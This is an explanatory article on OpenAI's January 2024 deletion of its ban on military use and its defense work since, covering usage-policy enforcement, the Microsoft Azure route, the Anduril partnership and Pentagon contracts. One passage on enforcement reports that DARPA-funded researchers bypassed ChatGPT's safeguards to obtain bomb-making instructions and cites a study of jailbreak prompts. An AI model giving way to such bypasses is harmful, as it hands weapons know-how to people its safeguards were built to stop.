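# OpenAI's removal of its ban on military use in January 2024, and its defense work since

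## What the ban covered before 2024 and how it was enforced

OpenAI, the American company that makes ChatGPT, barred customers from using its AI models for "military and warfare" purposes until 10 January 2024. That day it published rewritten rules without those words and did not announce a change on military use. The news site The Intercept reported the deletion two days later in *OpenAI Quietly Deletes Ban on Using ChatGPT for “Military and Warfare”* (2024). In December 2024 OpenAI partnered with the weapons maker Anduril. In June 2025 it signed a prototype agreement (a deal outside ordinary procurement rules, to develop and test something new) worth up to $200 million with the US Department of Defense, or the Pentagon, which the Trump administration has called the Department of War since September 2025. In February 2026 OpenAI put a version of ChatGPT on the Pentagon's internal website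 for unclassified work, and at the end of the month it announced an agreement to deploy its models in classified environments. The company says it will not allow its models to be used for mass domestic surveillance, directing autonomous weapons, or high-stakes automated decisions. Critics doubt that it can hold the military to those limits, and the contract wording is in dispute. In September 2026 The Intercept (2026) reported that Pentagon contract papers contained the phrase "minimal refusal rates" (a refusal is when a model declines to do what a user asks). The Pentagon replied that the phrase appears in no active contract with OpenAI. Under OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026), in force since 20 November, customers may not use the models for weapons and need the company's approval for any national security purpose.

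### Whom a usage policy binds

A usage policy, which researchers also call an acceptable use policy, sets out what customers may do with a company's AI models. In *Acceptable Use Policies for Foundation Models*, Klyman (2024) compared the policies of 30 developers as of April 2024 and counted 127 different restrictions. Bans on disinformation and on harassment each appeared in 26 policies, but only seven policies mentioned weapons. Neither the EU's AI Act nor the voluntary commitments that AI companies gave the US government required anyone to enforce these rules, so a developer writes them, decides what they mean and can change them.

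OpenAI's usage policies bound users by contract. The February 2023 version of *Usage policies* (OpenAI, 2023) applied to "all users of OpenAI's models, tools, and services". Individuals accepted it through the terms of use, which forbade them to violate the usage policies (OpenAI, 2023). Companies accepted it through OpenAI's *Business terms* (2023), in which a firm that built a product on OpenAI's models also promised not to let the product's users break the rules. If the firm sold that product to an army and soldiers used it for something the policy banned, the firm had broken its contract with OpenAI and had to cover OpenAI's costs if a third party sued over the violation.

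### The means of enforcement

OpenAI at first required developers to submit their applications for review and wait for approval before launching them. According to the changelog at the foot of its policy, on 25 October 2022 the company began letting developers launch without waiting, provided they complied with the rules. On 9 November it stopped requiring them to register applications and said it would instead watch for violations with "a combination of automated and manual methods". ChatGPT came out three weeks later. By the time the public and the Pentagon took a strong interest in the technology, developers no longer had to tell OpenAI what they were using its models for.

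A company can also build its rules into the model, which Klyman says can be done by training the model to refuse forbidden requests or by running a classifier, a second program that filters out forbidden answers. OpenAI trained GPT-4 to refuse direct requests for illicit advice. Refusals work much better for banning content, such as bomb-making instructions, than for banning military use, because a supply officer who wants a purchasing rule summarized types more or less what a civilian clerk would. The refusals were also fairly easy to get around. In October 2023, Alvaro Velasquez, a program manager at DARPA, the Pentagon's advanced research agency, told a defense industry symposium that researchers he funded had completely bypassed ChatGPT's safeguards and got it to explain how to make a bomb, as The Washington Times (2024) reported.

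OpenAI could otherwise punish violations only after the fact. If it discovered one, it could ask the customer to change the product, and for repeated or serious violations it could suspend or close the account. It promised to make reasonable efforts to warn business customers and let them fix the problem first. Enforcement depended on OpenAI discovering violations and choosing to act on them. Outsiders can seldom check whether it did either because, as Klyman found, developers rarely disclose how they enforce their policies.

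### The old clause

OpenAI listed the ban under the heading "Activity that has high risk of physical harm". *Do Anything Now* (2023), a study of prompts that defeat chatbots' safeguards, reproduced OpenAI's four examples of such activity: "weapons development"; "military and warfare"; the running of critical infrastructure in energy, transportation and water; and content that promotes self-harm. *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (2024) quoted the first two in January 2024, the month OpenAI removed "military and warfare".

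A ban on weapons development alone would have left an army free to use ChatGPT for payroll, translation or intelligence summaries. But the policy also listed "military and warfare" as a separate item, which seems to rule out all of those uses. The Intercept read the clause this way, and it is the natural reading.

The ban can also be read more narrowly. Military work was listed as an example under a heading about activity with a high risk of physical harm, so someone could argue that the ban applied only where that risk was present and would have allowed military payroll work. Neither side of the later argument has cited a published ruling from OpenAI on this point. After removing the ban, OpenAI told The Washington Times that "it was not clear" whether its work with DARPA on securing open-source software "would have been allowed under 'military'" in the old policy. OpenAI had an obvious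 interest by then in calling the old rule vague, but its statement still matters because it wrote the rule and was the only judge of what it covered.

The words "military and warfare" most likely entered the policy on 15 February 2023. According to the changelog, OpenAI merged two older documents that day, one on use cases and one on content, and gave "more specific guidance" on what it disallowed in industries it considered high risk. A copy of that version already has the heading about physical harm. The Intercept quoted "military and warfare" from the live page in May 2023, and the changelog has no entry between the February merger and the January 2024 rewrite. The merger therefore added the words or they were already there, unless OpenAI edited the page without logging it.

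OpenAI may have had an earlier ban. The changelog goes back to February 2021, when the document was a set of "use case guidelines", and by November of that year the document included a list of disallowed uses. The changelog entries from 2021 and 2022 mention Tweet generators, code and copywriting but not the military. These entries are too brief to rule out an earlier ban, since even the entry for January 2024, when OpenAI removed the ban, does not mention the military. Based on the dates, the explicit ban, in the form people later argued over, stood for at least eight months and probably for just under eleven.

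### The question OpenAI would not answer

The first public test came on 8 March 2023, within weeks of the February merger. At an intelligence conference in northern Virginia, Phillip Chudoba, a senior official at the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, was asked how his office might use AI. The agency turns maps, satellite photographs and other geographic data into intelligence for the military and the spy services. He brought up ChatGPT and said he expected tools like it, combined with the agency's data, to predict things a human analyst might not have thought of.

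For its article *Can the Pentagon Use ChatGPT?* (2023), The Intercept asked OpenAI about Chudoba's remarks. Sam Altman, the chief executive, referred the reporter to a spokesperson, Alex Beck, who would not comment on them. Asked how OpenAI would enforce its policy in such a case, Beck sent a link to the policy and declined to say more. Microsoft, OpenAI's main investor, declined to comment.

Sarah Myers West, managing director of the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, told The Intercept that the episode exposed "the weakness of leaving it to companies to police themselves". Lucy Suchman, an anthropologist at Lancaster University who studies military technology, thought OpenAI looked "ill-prepared to be accountable for their own policy". Both criticisms are fair up to a point, but Chudoba had described a hope with no contract behind it, and declining to discuss a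 hypothetical customer is not the same as accepting one. The exchange is evidence that OpenAI would not commit to enforcing the ban against the Pentagon, but it doesn't show that the company had decided not to enforce it.

In January 2024, around the time of the deletion, The Intercept looked through custom chatbots that people had built on ChatGPT and offered through OpenAI. It found signs in some of them that US military personnel were already using the technology for paperwork. This is little evidence of how many people used the bots or whether their commanders knew. It is consistent with the weakness in refusals, since a request to tidy up a form would not set off a filter.

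### The route through Microsoft

A much larger opening appeared in June 2023, while OpenAI's ban was in full force. Microsoft sells access to OpenAI's models through Azure OpenAI, part of its cloud business, Azure. That month it extended the product to Azure Government, its cloud for federal, state and local agencies. Microsoft had built a connection that let agencies use the models in its commercial cloud while staying inside the more secure government one. Azure Government's customers included the Pentagon. The Defense Technical Information Center, a Pentagon office that gathers and shares military research, planned to experiment with the models, according to a Bloomberg report reprinted by the trade site Data Center Knowledge.

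Whether the ban applied to that office depended on its contract. An agency that bought from OpenAI accepted OpenAI's usage policy, while one that bought from Microsoft signed with Microsoft and was bound by OpenAI's rules only if Microsoft passed them on. Klyman notes that developers' contracts with cloud companies often contain use restrictions, but that it is unclear how far those contracts change the developer's own policy.

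Microsoft promoted OpenAI's models for military use while OpenAI's ban was in place. On 17 October 2023, a Microsoft technology specialist, Nehemiah Kuhns, gave a presentation at Los Angeles Air Force Base on using generative AI with Pentagon data. The journalist Jack Poulson reported in *'Your AI is Your Rifle'* that he had found the slides among materials a Pentagon training contractor had left on its public website. One slide proposed using Azure OpenAI to analyze images and video "for surveillance and security purposes", and using DALL-E, OpenAI's image generator, to make pictures for training battle management systems, the software that helps commanders direct forces in combat. A month earlier, Kuhns had said on a podcast that Microsoft had agreed to let federal customers opt out of Azure's guardrails because of the nature of their work.

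Poulson asked both companies about the slide. Microsoft called it an example of "potential use cases", informed by conversations with customers, and would not comment on whether its dealings with the military violated OpenAI's ban. OpenAI said it had no part in the presentation and no evidence that anyone had used its models for surveillance in this way. It also said that it does "not offer opt-outs to our usage policies" and referred Poulson to Microsoft for questions about Microsoft's policies. These answers are hard to reconcile. If OpenAI's policy covered Azure customers and allowed no exceptions, Microsoft was advertising violations of it; if the policy did not cover them, the ban on military use had never applied to military buyers who went through OpenAI's biggest partner.

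The strongest claim of actual use came in March 2026, when WIRED reported, citing unnamed sources, that the Pentagon had experimented with Microsoft's Azure OpenAI service during 2023. According to Gizmodo's *Pentagon Reportedly Used Microsoft Workaround to Test OpenAI Models, Despite Ban*, a Microsoft spokesperson confirmed to WIRED that the service became available to the US government that year under Microsoft's terms of service. The spokesperson did not say when the Pentagon got access, and neither company immediately answered Gizmodo's questions. Microsoft's statement suggests that Pentagon testers worked under Microsoft's rules and never agreed to OpenAI's. If so, "workaround" describes the testing better than "violation". The reports describe experiments, and none of them shows the military using OpenAI's models in an operation while the ban was in force.

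The same route carried later and larger purchases, after OpenAI had dropped the ban. The Intercept, in *U.S. Military Makes First Confirmed OpenAI Purchase for War-Fighting Forces* (2024), obtained a procurement document dated 30 September 2024 from US Africa Command, which runs American military operations on most of the continent. The command wanted to buy Azure services worth less than $15 million without considering other sellers, and it listed "OpenAI tools" among the features that made Microsoft's cloud "essential" to its mission. The document gives little idea of what the command would do with them beyond data processing and analysis. Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, who had earlier done safety evaluations for OpenAI, called even that "extremely alarming", because the tools regularly make things up. (The Intercept had been suing both OpenAI and Microsoft over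 the use of its journalism since February 2024, but its account rests on the command's own paper.)

Microsoft did not immediately respond. OpenAI replied that it "does not have a partnership with US Africa Command" and referred questions to Microsoft. That statement was accurate, and would also have been accurate in 2023. In April 2025, Microsoft (2025) announced that the Pentagon had authorized Azure OpenAI for Impact Level 6, the tier for information classified up to secret. OpenAI's own agreement for classified networks came ten months later.

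## What the January 2024 rewrite changed and why OpenAI said it made it

On 10 January 2024 OpenAI replaced its list of forbidden uses with four short rules for all its services, plus separate lists for developers and for people offering custom chatbots in its store. The four rules, reproduced by the website WiredWhite, require users to obey the law and forbid them to use the service "to harm yourself or others", pass on its output to harm others, or get around OpenAI's safeguards. The rule against harming yourself or others replaced the old heading about physical harm.

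| | Before 10 January 2024 | From 10 January 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| General rule | No "activity that has high risk of physical harm" | Don't use the service "to harm yourself or others" |
| Weapons | "weapons development" | "develop or use weapons" |
| Armed forces | "military and warfare" | No mention |
| Other examples | Running critical infrastructure; content that promotes self-harm | Promoting suicide or self-harm; injuring others; destroying property; unauthorized breaches of security |

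The Decoder's *OpenAI no longer explicitly excludes the use of its AI systems* includes screenshots of both versions of the policy. The weapons ban became slightly wider, because its examples now cover using weapons as well as developing them. The rewrite removed the ban on all other military uses.

OpenAI's changelog entry for that day gave the purpose of the update as "to be clearer and provide more service-specific guidance". This was true of the page as a whole, but it did not indicate that the military ban had been removed. Even *OpenAI introduces acceptable uses for API and custom GPTs* (Bai, 2024), a summary of the rewrite for Open Terms Archive, a project that tracks companies' terms, does not mention the military. Bai wrote that the universal rules "integrated the preexisting restrictions", with new phrasing and added examples.

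### Four cases under both texts

How much the deletion mattered depends on the particular military use and on how the old clause is read. The natural reading is that it banned all military use, but it can also be read narrowly as banning only military uses that are physically dangerous.

An engineer who asked ChatGPT to help design a warhead would clearly have broken both the old and new policies, because both prohibited developing weapons. This is true even though governments may lawfully build warheads.

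The new text plainly allows a tool that secures open-source code for DARPA, because repairing code injures nobody and the new rule on computer security covers only "unauthorized activities". Bloomberg's *OpenAI Is Working With US Military on Cybersecurity Tools* (2024) reports that OpenAI was helping with DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge, a contest to produce software that automatically fixes vulnerabilities, alongside Anthropic, Google and Microsoft. The old text forbids this work on its natural reading, since DARPA belongs to the Pentagon, but permits it on the narrow one. Within four days of the rewrite, OpenAI said it was "already working" with DARPA, so the work had almost certainly begun while the ban was in force. Either OpenAI had read its own ban narrowly or it had not thought the ban applied to its own projects.

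The old policy divided procurement paperwork in the same way. The new policy allowed a supply officer to use ChatGPT to process orders for boots and fuel, but it was less clear whether it allowed orders for missiles. Its examples covered developing and using weapons, not buying them, though OpenAI could still have decided that buying them counted as harming others. Fox Walker, an analyst at the research company GlobalData, saw many possible uses. In comments published by Army Technology, Walker said that budgeting tools and non-lethal technology could help commanders without harming anyone or creating new weapons. Walker also included "the development of military strategy", although strategy can involve planning to harm people.

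The hard case is an intelligence summary that officers use to choose targets. The old text ruled this out on either reading, since the work is military and its purpose is physical harm. Under the new text, one can argue either way. OpenAI forbade using its service to "injure others", and an officer who forwards the summary to the people planning a strike could be said to pass on its output to harm others, though OpenAI's examples of that were things like scams, harassment and promoting violence. The argument that the new text allows it is that the model only condensed some reports, while one person picked the target and another fired.

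Semafor's *OpenAI is working with the Pentagon on cybersecurity projects* cited a report by The Information that the new policy would likely let OpenAI supply the Pentagon with software to help analysts interpret data. Semafor doubted that such work stays separate from fighting, noting that software for analyzing large amounts of data had let artillery crews in Ukraine learn quickly of nearby Russian targets and fire much faster.

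The Intercept asked OpenAI whether the harm rule covered all military use, but Niko Felix, a spokesperson, declined to say. Felix repeated the examples from the rule and added that they applied to any use, "including by the military". This confirms that the rule covers the warhead, which was already clear, but not whether it covers the targeting summary.

### Two explanations in a week

Felix's first explanation was simplicity. OpenAI had wanted "universal principles that are both easy to remember and apply", because ordinary users could now build their own chatbots on ChatGPT. A principle such as "Don't harm others", Felix said, was "broad yet easily grasped". Simplicity is a decent reason to shorten a long policy, but it doesn't explain why OpenAI deleted "military and warfare", because the new rule still included a list of examples and those three words would barely have lengthened it.

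Within days, OpenAI gave a different explanation. Felix wrote in a second email to The Intercept that the company wanted to pursue "national security use cases that align with our mission", and cited the DARPA project. A spokesperson told Engadget, in *OpenAI's policy no longer explicitly bans the use of its technology*, that the old policy had left it unclear whether OpenAI could do such work, and that the update was meant "to provide clarity and the ability to have these discussions". So OpenAI had removed the words on purpose, at least partly to make room for work with the military, but had not said so in the changelog.

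On 16 January, Anna Makanju, OpenAI's vice president of global affairs, told Bloomberg at the World Economic Forum in Davos that the deletion was part of a broader update to keep up with new uses of OpenAI's tools. She said the company had previously had "essentially a blanket prohibition on military", which many people thought ruled out uses they considered worthwhile. She mentioned early talks with the US government about preventing suicide among veterans, and said OpenAI still banned using its technology to develop weapons, destroy property or harm people.

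Makanju's account doesn't fit well with the statement to Engadget. If the old clause was a blanket prohibition, as Makanju described it, then it forbade the DARPA work and OpenAI had lifted a ban. The statement to Engadget suggests that the clause was unclear and OpenAI had only clarified it. That version is more favorable to the company, but Makanju's is closer to the wording of the old policy.

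Neither version explains why OpenAI deleted the whole ban. To help DARPA fix open-source software, it could have kept the ban and added an exception for defensive cybersecurity. Deleting the ban also made it debatable whether the targeting summary was allowed, a change the DARPA project did not require. The phrase "the ability to have these discussions" suggests that OpenAI wanted room for projects it had not yet chosen, though its statements from that month don't show which ones it had in mind.

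### What the critics objected to

Heidy Khlaaf, then engineering director at the cybersecurity firm Trail of Bits, told The Intercept that OpenAI had moved from a test of safety to a test of legality. The old policy had clearly disallowed military work, she said, while the new one "emphasizes flexibility and compliance with the law", and a great deal of warfare is lawful. OpenAI's introduction to the rules supports her, saying that users should have flexibility "so long as you comply with the law" and harm nobody. But she overstates the point on weapons, because the harm rule is separate from the rule about obeying the law. OpenAI still banned even lawful weapons development, as Felix and Makanju both pointed out. She was right about other military work, which OpenAI had once banned by name and now allowed if it was lawful and satisfied a harm rule whose scope the company would not define.

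Khlaaf also argued that language models are too unreliable for war because they make things up and carry biases. She said military use could "only lead to imprecise and biased operations" and more civilian deaths. OpenAI's statements in January 2024 did not address this. OpenAI did so in the national security principles it released in July 2026 with *Our approach to government and national security partnerships* (2026). It wrote there that AI must be "reliable enough for the purpose", and that human reviewers may defer to a system's output or lack the time to assess it. OpenAI thus conceded much of what worried Khlaaf, but it concluded that military users need safeguards, whereas she had concluded that they should not use the models for warfare.

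To show that OpenAI knew the risks, Khlaaf cited a paper she had written with four of its researchers. *A Hazard Analysis Framework for Code Synthesis Large Language Models* (Khlaaf, Mishkin and colleagues, 2022) examined Codex, an OpenAI model that writes computer code. The paper scored each hazard by severity and probability, and based the probability scale on a Pentagon safety standard. In one sample hazard, someone describes an aerospace or weapons system to Codex and gets back working parts of it, which makes it easier for malicious states or political groups to build things that kill people. The paper rated this hazard catastrophic but improbable, because Codex could then manage only narrow, tightly specified tasks. Under the paper's scheme, that combination was acceptable once management had reviewed it. The paper warned that the risk could grow as the model improved.

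This is narrower than press accounts suggested. Army Technology, for example, described the paper as flagging the risks of using language models for warfare. Khlaaf and her co-authors were worried about malicious people building weapons with Codex, a use OpenAI still prohibited after the rewrite. They did not assess an army using a chatbot to write intelligence summaries. The paper supports Khlaaf better on reliability. It reports that Codex often recommended functions and variables that did not exist, and it warns that developers might trust it with "mission-critical output" and stop checking, which it calls "falling asleep at the wheel". An intelligence analyst with many reports to read could also stop checking a chatbot's summaries.

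Lucy Suchman, an anthropologist of military technology, thought the narrower wording left OpenAI free to support "operational infrastructures" as long as nobody was developing the weapon itself. She called it "disingenuous" to contribute to warfighting systems while claiming to have no part in weapons, because a weapon cannot be separated from the command and control around it. The closest OpenAI came to a reply was Felix's assurance that the military, too, may not use its technology to injure others. If OpenAI read "injure" as broadly as Suchman reads "weapon", that rule would forbid the targeting summary and answer most of her objection, but Felix would not commit to that reading.

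Her argument is hard to limit, however. Command systems depend on networks, and networks depend on the kind of open-source software that DARPA wanted to secure. Applied consistently, the argument leads back to a ban on any work for a military. The Intercept more or less accepted this, and wrote that even nonviolent uses would aid "an institution whose main purpose is lethality". Someone who thinks democracies need armies will want to apply the argument less broadly, and the targeting summary is a sensible place to draw the line, because so few steps separate the model's output from people's deaths.

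Sarah Myers West of the AI Now Institute said the new language was vague and raised questions about how OpenAI meant to enforce it. OpenAI said the rewrite provided clarity. It did clarify the status of the DARPA project, but it made the status of the targeting summary less clear, since the old clause had given a firm answer and OpenAI now declined to give one. Myers West also objected to the timing, calling it "a notable moment" to remove the words when AI systems were in use "in the targeting of civilians in Gaza". Her concern was that OpenAI had loosened its rule during a war that showed the rule's purpose, though she did not claim that its models were among those systems. OpenAI's public explanations that month did not mention Gaza.

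### The clause after 2024

OpenAI revised the policy again on 29 January 2025, the month after it announced its partnership with Anduril. In its changelog, OpenAI described the revision only as clarifying "prohibitions under applicable laws".

The revision of 29 October 2025 mattered more. OpenAI now forbade "weapons development, procurement, or use", explicitly including conventional weapons as well as chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and explosive ones. It also forbade using its services for "national security or intelligence purposes without our review and approval", and automating high-stakes decisions without human review in sensitive areas including national security. The changelog entry refers to "a universal set of policies across OpenAI products and services" and mentions none of these rules.

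These clauses change several of the answers. The missile order, which the 2024 examples had left out, was now explicitly forbidden. The DARPA tool and the targeting summary both needed OpenAI's approval. An officer who read the summary before choosing a target would probably have satisfied the rule on human review, since that rule concerned automated decisions. The answer for ordinary army paperwork depended on whether payroll counts as a "national security purpose", which the policy did not define. In less than two years, OpenAI's policy had gone from forbidding military work, to not mentioning it, to allowing it with the company's approval.

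In a 12 May letter to Amnesty International, OpenAI (2026) said its policies "have long prohibited" the automation of high-stakes decisions in areas like national security without appropriate human review. The clause that names national security was six and a half months old at the time. The claim has some basis, because OpenAI's February 2023 policy disallowed "high risk government decision-making". But the four universal rules of January 2024 include neither that phrase nor a mention of human review.

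The current policy took effect on 20 November 2026. OpenAI kept the weapons ban word for word and extended the approval requirement to law enforcement. It widened the human review rule from "decisions" to "actions", which include transactions, submissions and other steps that materially affect a person's rights or safety. A new section lets OpenAI exempt particular partners from "certain restrictions" case by case, for example for national security work. The section does not list the restrictions OpenAI is willing to waive, and it does not exclude the weapons ban from them. OpenAI's national security principles also do not list weapons development among the uses they rule out. Whether the policy forbids work on a warhead is therefore not quite as clear as it was in 2024, though this does not show that OpenAI has exempted anyone from the weapons ban. Customers with older contracts also keep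 whatever those contracts expressly permit, according to OpenAI's *November 2026 Usage Policies update* (2026).

Approved national security customers must also follow the July 2026 principles, in which OpenAI answered the question that Felix had declined to answer. Uses related to targeting are "not categorically disallowed", and neither are offensive military operations. OpenAI promises "heightened scrutiny" of systems that automate substantial parts of targeting. It requires "appropriate human judgment" over the use of force, but this "does not require a human decision on every discrete system action". People must make informed decisions beforehand about what type of target a system may engage, for how long, over what area and under what constraints. This is much looser than most readers would expect from the phrase "human review" in the usage policy.

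OpenAI says the principles will become clearer as it applies them, and compares this to how courts build up case law. Unlike courts, which publish their rulings, OpenAI has promised to share its precedents "with the company".

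## From the Anduril partnership to a military version of ChatGPT

In October 2024, nine months after it deleted the ban, OpenAI described how it approves national security work. In a statement timed to a White House memorandum on AI and national security, OpenAI (2024) said that its Product Policy and National Security teams formally evaluated each proposed use against the usage policy and against democratic values, safety, responsibility and accountability. OpenAI had developed this framework "over the past several months", so it seems to have removed the ban before working out the replacement.

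OpenAI also defended the work in the statement, arguing that democracies should lead in AI and that countries that respect freedom and human rights should learn how AI can "protect people, deter adversaries, and even prevent future conflict". It gave mild examples, such as its existing work with DARPA on cyber defense and the US Agency for International Development's use of ChatGPT to cut paperwork. It said it might later help with logistics, translation, or studying how to reduce civilian harm.

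This is a reasonable argument about who should have advanced AI, but it doesn't settle what an army may do with it. Armies deter adversaries by being able to hurt them, but OpenAI repeated in the same statement that nobody may use its technology to "harm people, destroy property, or develop weapons". OpenAI's safety value, protecting people from harm, gives no guidance when protecting some people means harming others, as it usually does in war. None of OpenAI's examples involved that conflict.

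OpenAI was already looking for military customers. A week earlier, Lazzaro (2024) noted in *OpenAI is quietly pitching its products to the U.S. military* that the company had teamed up with Carahsoft, a contractor that helps agencies buy from private firms. GPT-4 was also central to an August 2024 partnership through which Microsoft and the data company Palantir offered AI services to defense and intelligence agencies in classified environments.

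The deals that followed are at different stages, and press coverage often conflates them. The table leaves out the 2026 agreement for classified networks.

| Work | Date | What OpenAI supplies | Money | Stage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anduril partnership | December 2024 | Models to help defend against drones | No price announced | Announced |
| Prototype agreement | June 2025 | Prototypes, expertise and briefings | $200 million ceiling; $1,999,999 obligated by 31 March 2026 | Contracted |
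| Cyber Command | October 2025 | "AI platform training" | $3.5 million, all obligated | Contracted |
| ChatGPT Mil | Announced February 2026, launched August 2026 | A chatbot for unclassified work | No price announced | Deployed |
| NATO | November 2026 | Help with building AI agents | No price announced | Used in an exercise |

### Anduril and the drones

OpenAI and Anduril announced their partnership on 4 December 2024, six weeks after the national security statement. They wanted to improve the systems that protect American and allied troops from drones. Stone and Jain explained for Reuters that these systems detect drones and intercept them in the air.

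The companies divided the job into detecting, assessing and responding to threats. A radar or camera picks up an object. An operator, with help from software, then works out whether it is a bird, a friendly aircraft or an armed drone, and where it is going. If it is hostile, the operator can jam its signals or launch an interceptor to hit it. Anduril sells equipment for most of these steps. TurDef's *Anduril Announces Partnership with OpenAI* lists its command software, its Pulsar jammers, and two interceptors, the Roadrunner-M and the Anvil.

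A language model is best suited to the middle of the sequence. According to Anduril's press release, reprinted in ASDNews' *Anduril Partners with OpenAI to Advance US AI Leadership* (2024), the companies would explore using AI to "rapidly synthesize time-sensitive data" and reduce operators' workload. Anduril would supply its data on drone threats and operations to train the models. A model might, for example, combine a radar track, a camera image and a radio report into a short warning. It would be much less useful for steering an interceptor, which has to react in fractions of a second.

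Altman defended the partnership by saying it would help ensure that OpenAI's technology "protects U.S. military personnel". The release also promised "robust oversight", without describing it, and did not mention OpenAI's usage policy. The best argument that the partnership complied with that policy is that the model only informs an operator and the target is an unmanned machine.

That argument has gaps. The model's output would be about as close to the use of force as the targeting summary, though here the target is usually a drone. Because a hostile drone is also somebody's property, OpenAI's rule against destroying property would have stopped its customers from shooting one down if read literally. Few people would want that, so the company must have been reading its rules by their purpose rather than their wording.

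A more serious problem is that the argument that nobody gets hurt fails for piloted aircraft. The release clearly focused on unmanned aircraft, but it also described threats from "legacy manned platforms" and said the partnership aimed to protect troops from "unmanned drones and other aerial devices". The companies did not promise to keep OpenAI's models out of decisions about aircraft with people aboard.

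Axios' *OpenAI, Anduril partner on AI drone-defense plan* (2024) called drone defense the partnership's "initial focus", which leaves room for other work. The release gave no price or delivery date and did not name a military unit that would use the result. OpenAI left Anduril out when it listed its government collaborations in June 2025, and again when it described its existing Pentagon work in February 2026. Anduril is a private company, not an agency, so these omissions are weak evidence that the project stalled. The announcement shows only that the two companies meant to develop something together.

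### A $200 million ceiling

On 16 June 2025, OpenAI launched OpenAI for Government, which brought its public sector work under one name (OpenAI, 2025). It offered agencies ChatGPT in secure environments, practical support, early information about coming products and, "on a limited basis", custom models for national security. Existing customers included the Air Force Research Laboratory, NASA and the Treasury. OpenAI has since cut its prices to attract more government customers. *Expanding AI access and cyber defense* (OpenAI, 2026) announced that federal, state, local and tribal governments would not have to pay the license fee, normally $15 per user per month, and would get usage at half price.

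The initiative's first partnership was the prototype agreement with the Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office, which runs AI projects across the armed services. The Pentagon valued the agreement at $200 million and obligated $1,999,998 on signing, according to the award notice reproduced by the contract database HigherGov.

The larger number, which made the headlines, is the most the Pentagon may pay. The smaller one, one percent of that, is what it had legally committed at the start. The Pentagon would have to decide to commit more before spending the rest, and it may never do so.

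By 31 March 2026 the Pentagon had raised OpenAI's award from $1,999,998 to $1,999,999 and moved its end date from 15 June 2026 to 15 June 2027, according to HigherGov. The extra dollar was probably a bookkeeping entry that went with the extension. HigherGov also lists $1,999,998 for Anthropic's parallel agreement, signed in July 2025. The Pentagon seems to have started both companies on a standard sum, without pricing the particular work each would do.

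Breaking Defense's *‘OpenAI For Government’ launches with $200M win from Pentagon CDAO* (2025) contrasted the deal with Pentagon technology contracts that have huge advertised totals, run for years and guarantee only a small part of the money. The Pentagon did expect OpenAI to finish in about a year, but the article was wrong about the money, because this deal guaranteed only one percent of its $200 million total. Even the full amount would have equaled only two percent of the $10 billion in annual recurring revenue that OpenAI claimed at the time.

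According to the Pentagon's notice, OpenAI's award was made in June 2025, a month before Anthropic's, with an estimated completion date of July 2026. Other accounts give different dates. The Intercept's *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* dates the agreements with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, to July 2025. Bowden (2025), in *Pentagon Awards Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI Contracts*, called all four "two-year contracts", but OpenAI's lasts two years only if its extension is included. OpenAI wrote in February 2026 that it had announced the project "earlier this year".

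### What OpenAI agreed to do

OpenAI and the Pentagon described the agreement differently. In its launch announcement, OpenAI said it would help transform the Pentagon's "administrative operations". Its examples were health care for service members and their families, data on programs and purchasing, and cyber defense. The Pentagon's notice called for prototypes to address national security challenges "in both warfighting and enterprise domains". The Pentagon uses "enterprise" to mean office functions such as personnel and finance.

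An unnamed official at the Pentagon's AI office went further the next day, saying in DefenseScoop's *Pentagon tapping OpenAI, other vendors for ‘frontier AI’ projects* that OpenAI would "prototype agentic workflows", meaning software agents that carry out a series of tasks with limited supervision. The official added that the Pentagon needed such workflows to "increase Joint Force lethality and enterprise efficiencies".

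An OpenAI spokesperson told DefenseScoop that the contract would explore how the company's tools could "improve military operations and cybersecurity". The applications were "yet to be determined", the spokesperson said, but could include all of the company's services. Every use had to comply with OpenAI's usage policy, which banned developing or using weapons. In 2024 the Pentagon's AI office had published a list of warfighting uses for AI that ranged from logistics and operational planning to "weapons development and testing". OpenAI's policy ruled out the last of these but did not clearly rule out operational planning, which can also make a force more lethal.

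The Intercept obtained more than 400 pages on the four companies' agreements through a freedom of information lawsuit, though the government had heavily redacted many of the pages. The companies agreed to build prototypes that would "improve military advantage, military utility, or enhance military decision making". The documents mention warfighting, automated decision-making, logistics and military intelligence.

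Much of the agreement concerns the exchange of information. The Pentagon may give the companies test data for military uses, briefings on its missions and threats, and its plans for adopting AI. In return, the companies comment on those plans, brief officials on how their models perform, and forecast how the technology will develop. Their engineers and policy experts also take part in tabletop exercises, in which participants talk through a simulated crisis. The Pentagon hoped this exchange would help the companies refine their models for "intelligence analysis, cybersecurity, and autonomous systems".

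OpenAI therefore advises the Pentagon as well as supplying it. It helps the Pentagon decide how much AI to adopt, and it has an interest in the Pentagon adopting more. Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute raised a similar objection to another task, in which the companies predict the dangers of their own future models. She told The Intercept that AI companies' forecasts so far had offered little evidence and favored risks that suited them, such as an AI arms race, and she called for independent assessment. The Pentagon has a good reason to ask the companies, because they know about unreleased models before anyone else does, but it could still pay somebody else to check their forecasts.

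Sophia Goodfriend, a Cambridge researcher who studies AI and war, drew a stronger conclusion, telling The Intercept that the papers showed engineers working "in lockstep" with the Pentagon on "surveillance, targeting, and killing". The papers do support her claim of close cooperation, since an ordinary software sale involves much less exchange of briefings, data and staff time. They are weaker evidence, at least for OpenAI, that the work was on surveillance, targeting and killing. An "autonomous system" may be a weapon, a supply drone or a program that monitors a computer network, and the published passages don't specify which kind OpenAI worked on.

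The prototype agreement could also lead to a much bigger contract. OpenAI's spokesperson told DefenseScoop that it was "structured to lead into a potential follow-on production agreement". US law lets the Pentagon move from a successful prototype to production without a new competition if it opened the prototype to competition. HigherGov lists OpenAI's award as competed. This possibility may be worth more to OpenAI than the $2 million. The two sides expanded the prototype agreement in February 2026 and then used it as the basis for putting OpenAI's models on classified networks.

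### ChatGPT Mil

The clearest case of the military using an OpenAI product under an arrangement with OpenAI itself is GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's internal website for commercial AI models. The Pentagon opened the site in December 2025 with Google's Gemini. On 9 February 2026, when more than a million personnel were already using the site, the Pentagon said it would add ChatGPT, according to *Pentagon adding ChatGPT to its enterprise generative AI platform* (Harper, 2026).

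OpenAI's *Bringing ChatGPT to GenAI.mil* (2026) promised a custom version of ChatGPT for unclassified work. Staff could use it to summarize policy documents, draft contracts, write internal reports and support "research, planning, mission support, and administrative workflows". OpenAI said their data would stay inside the government's environment and that it would not use the data to train its public or commercial models.

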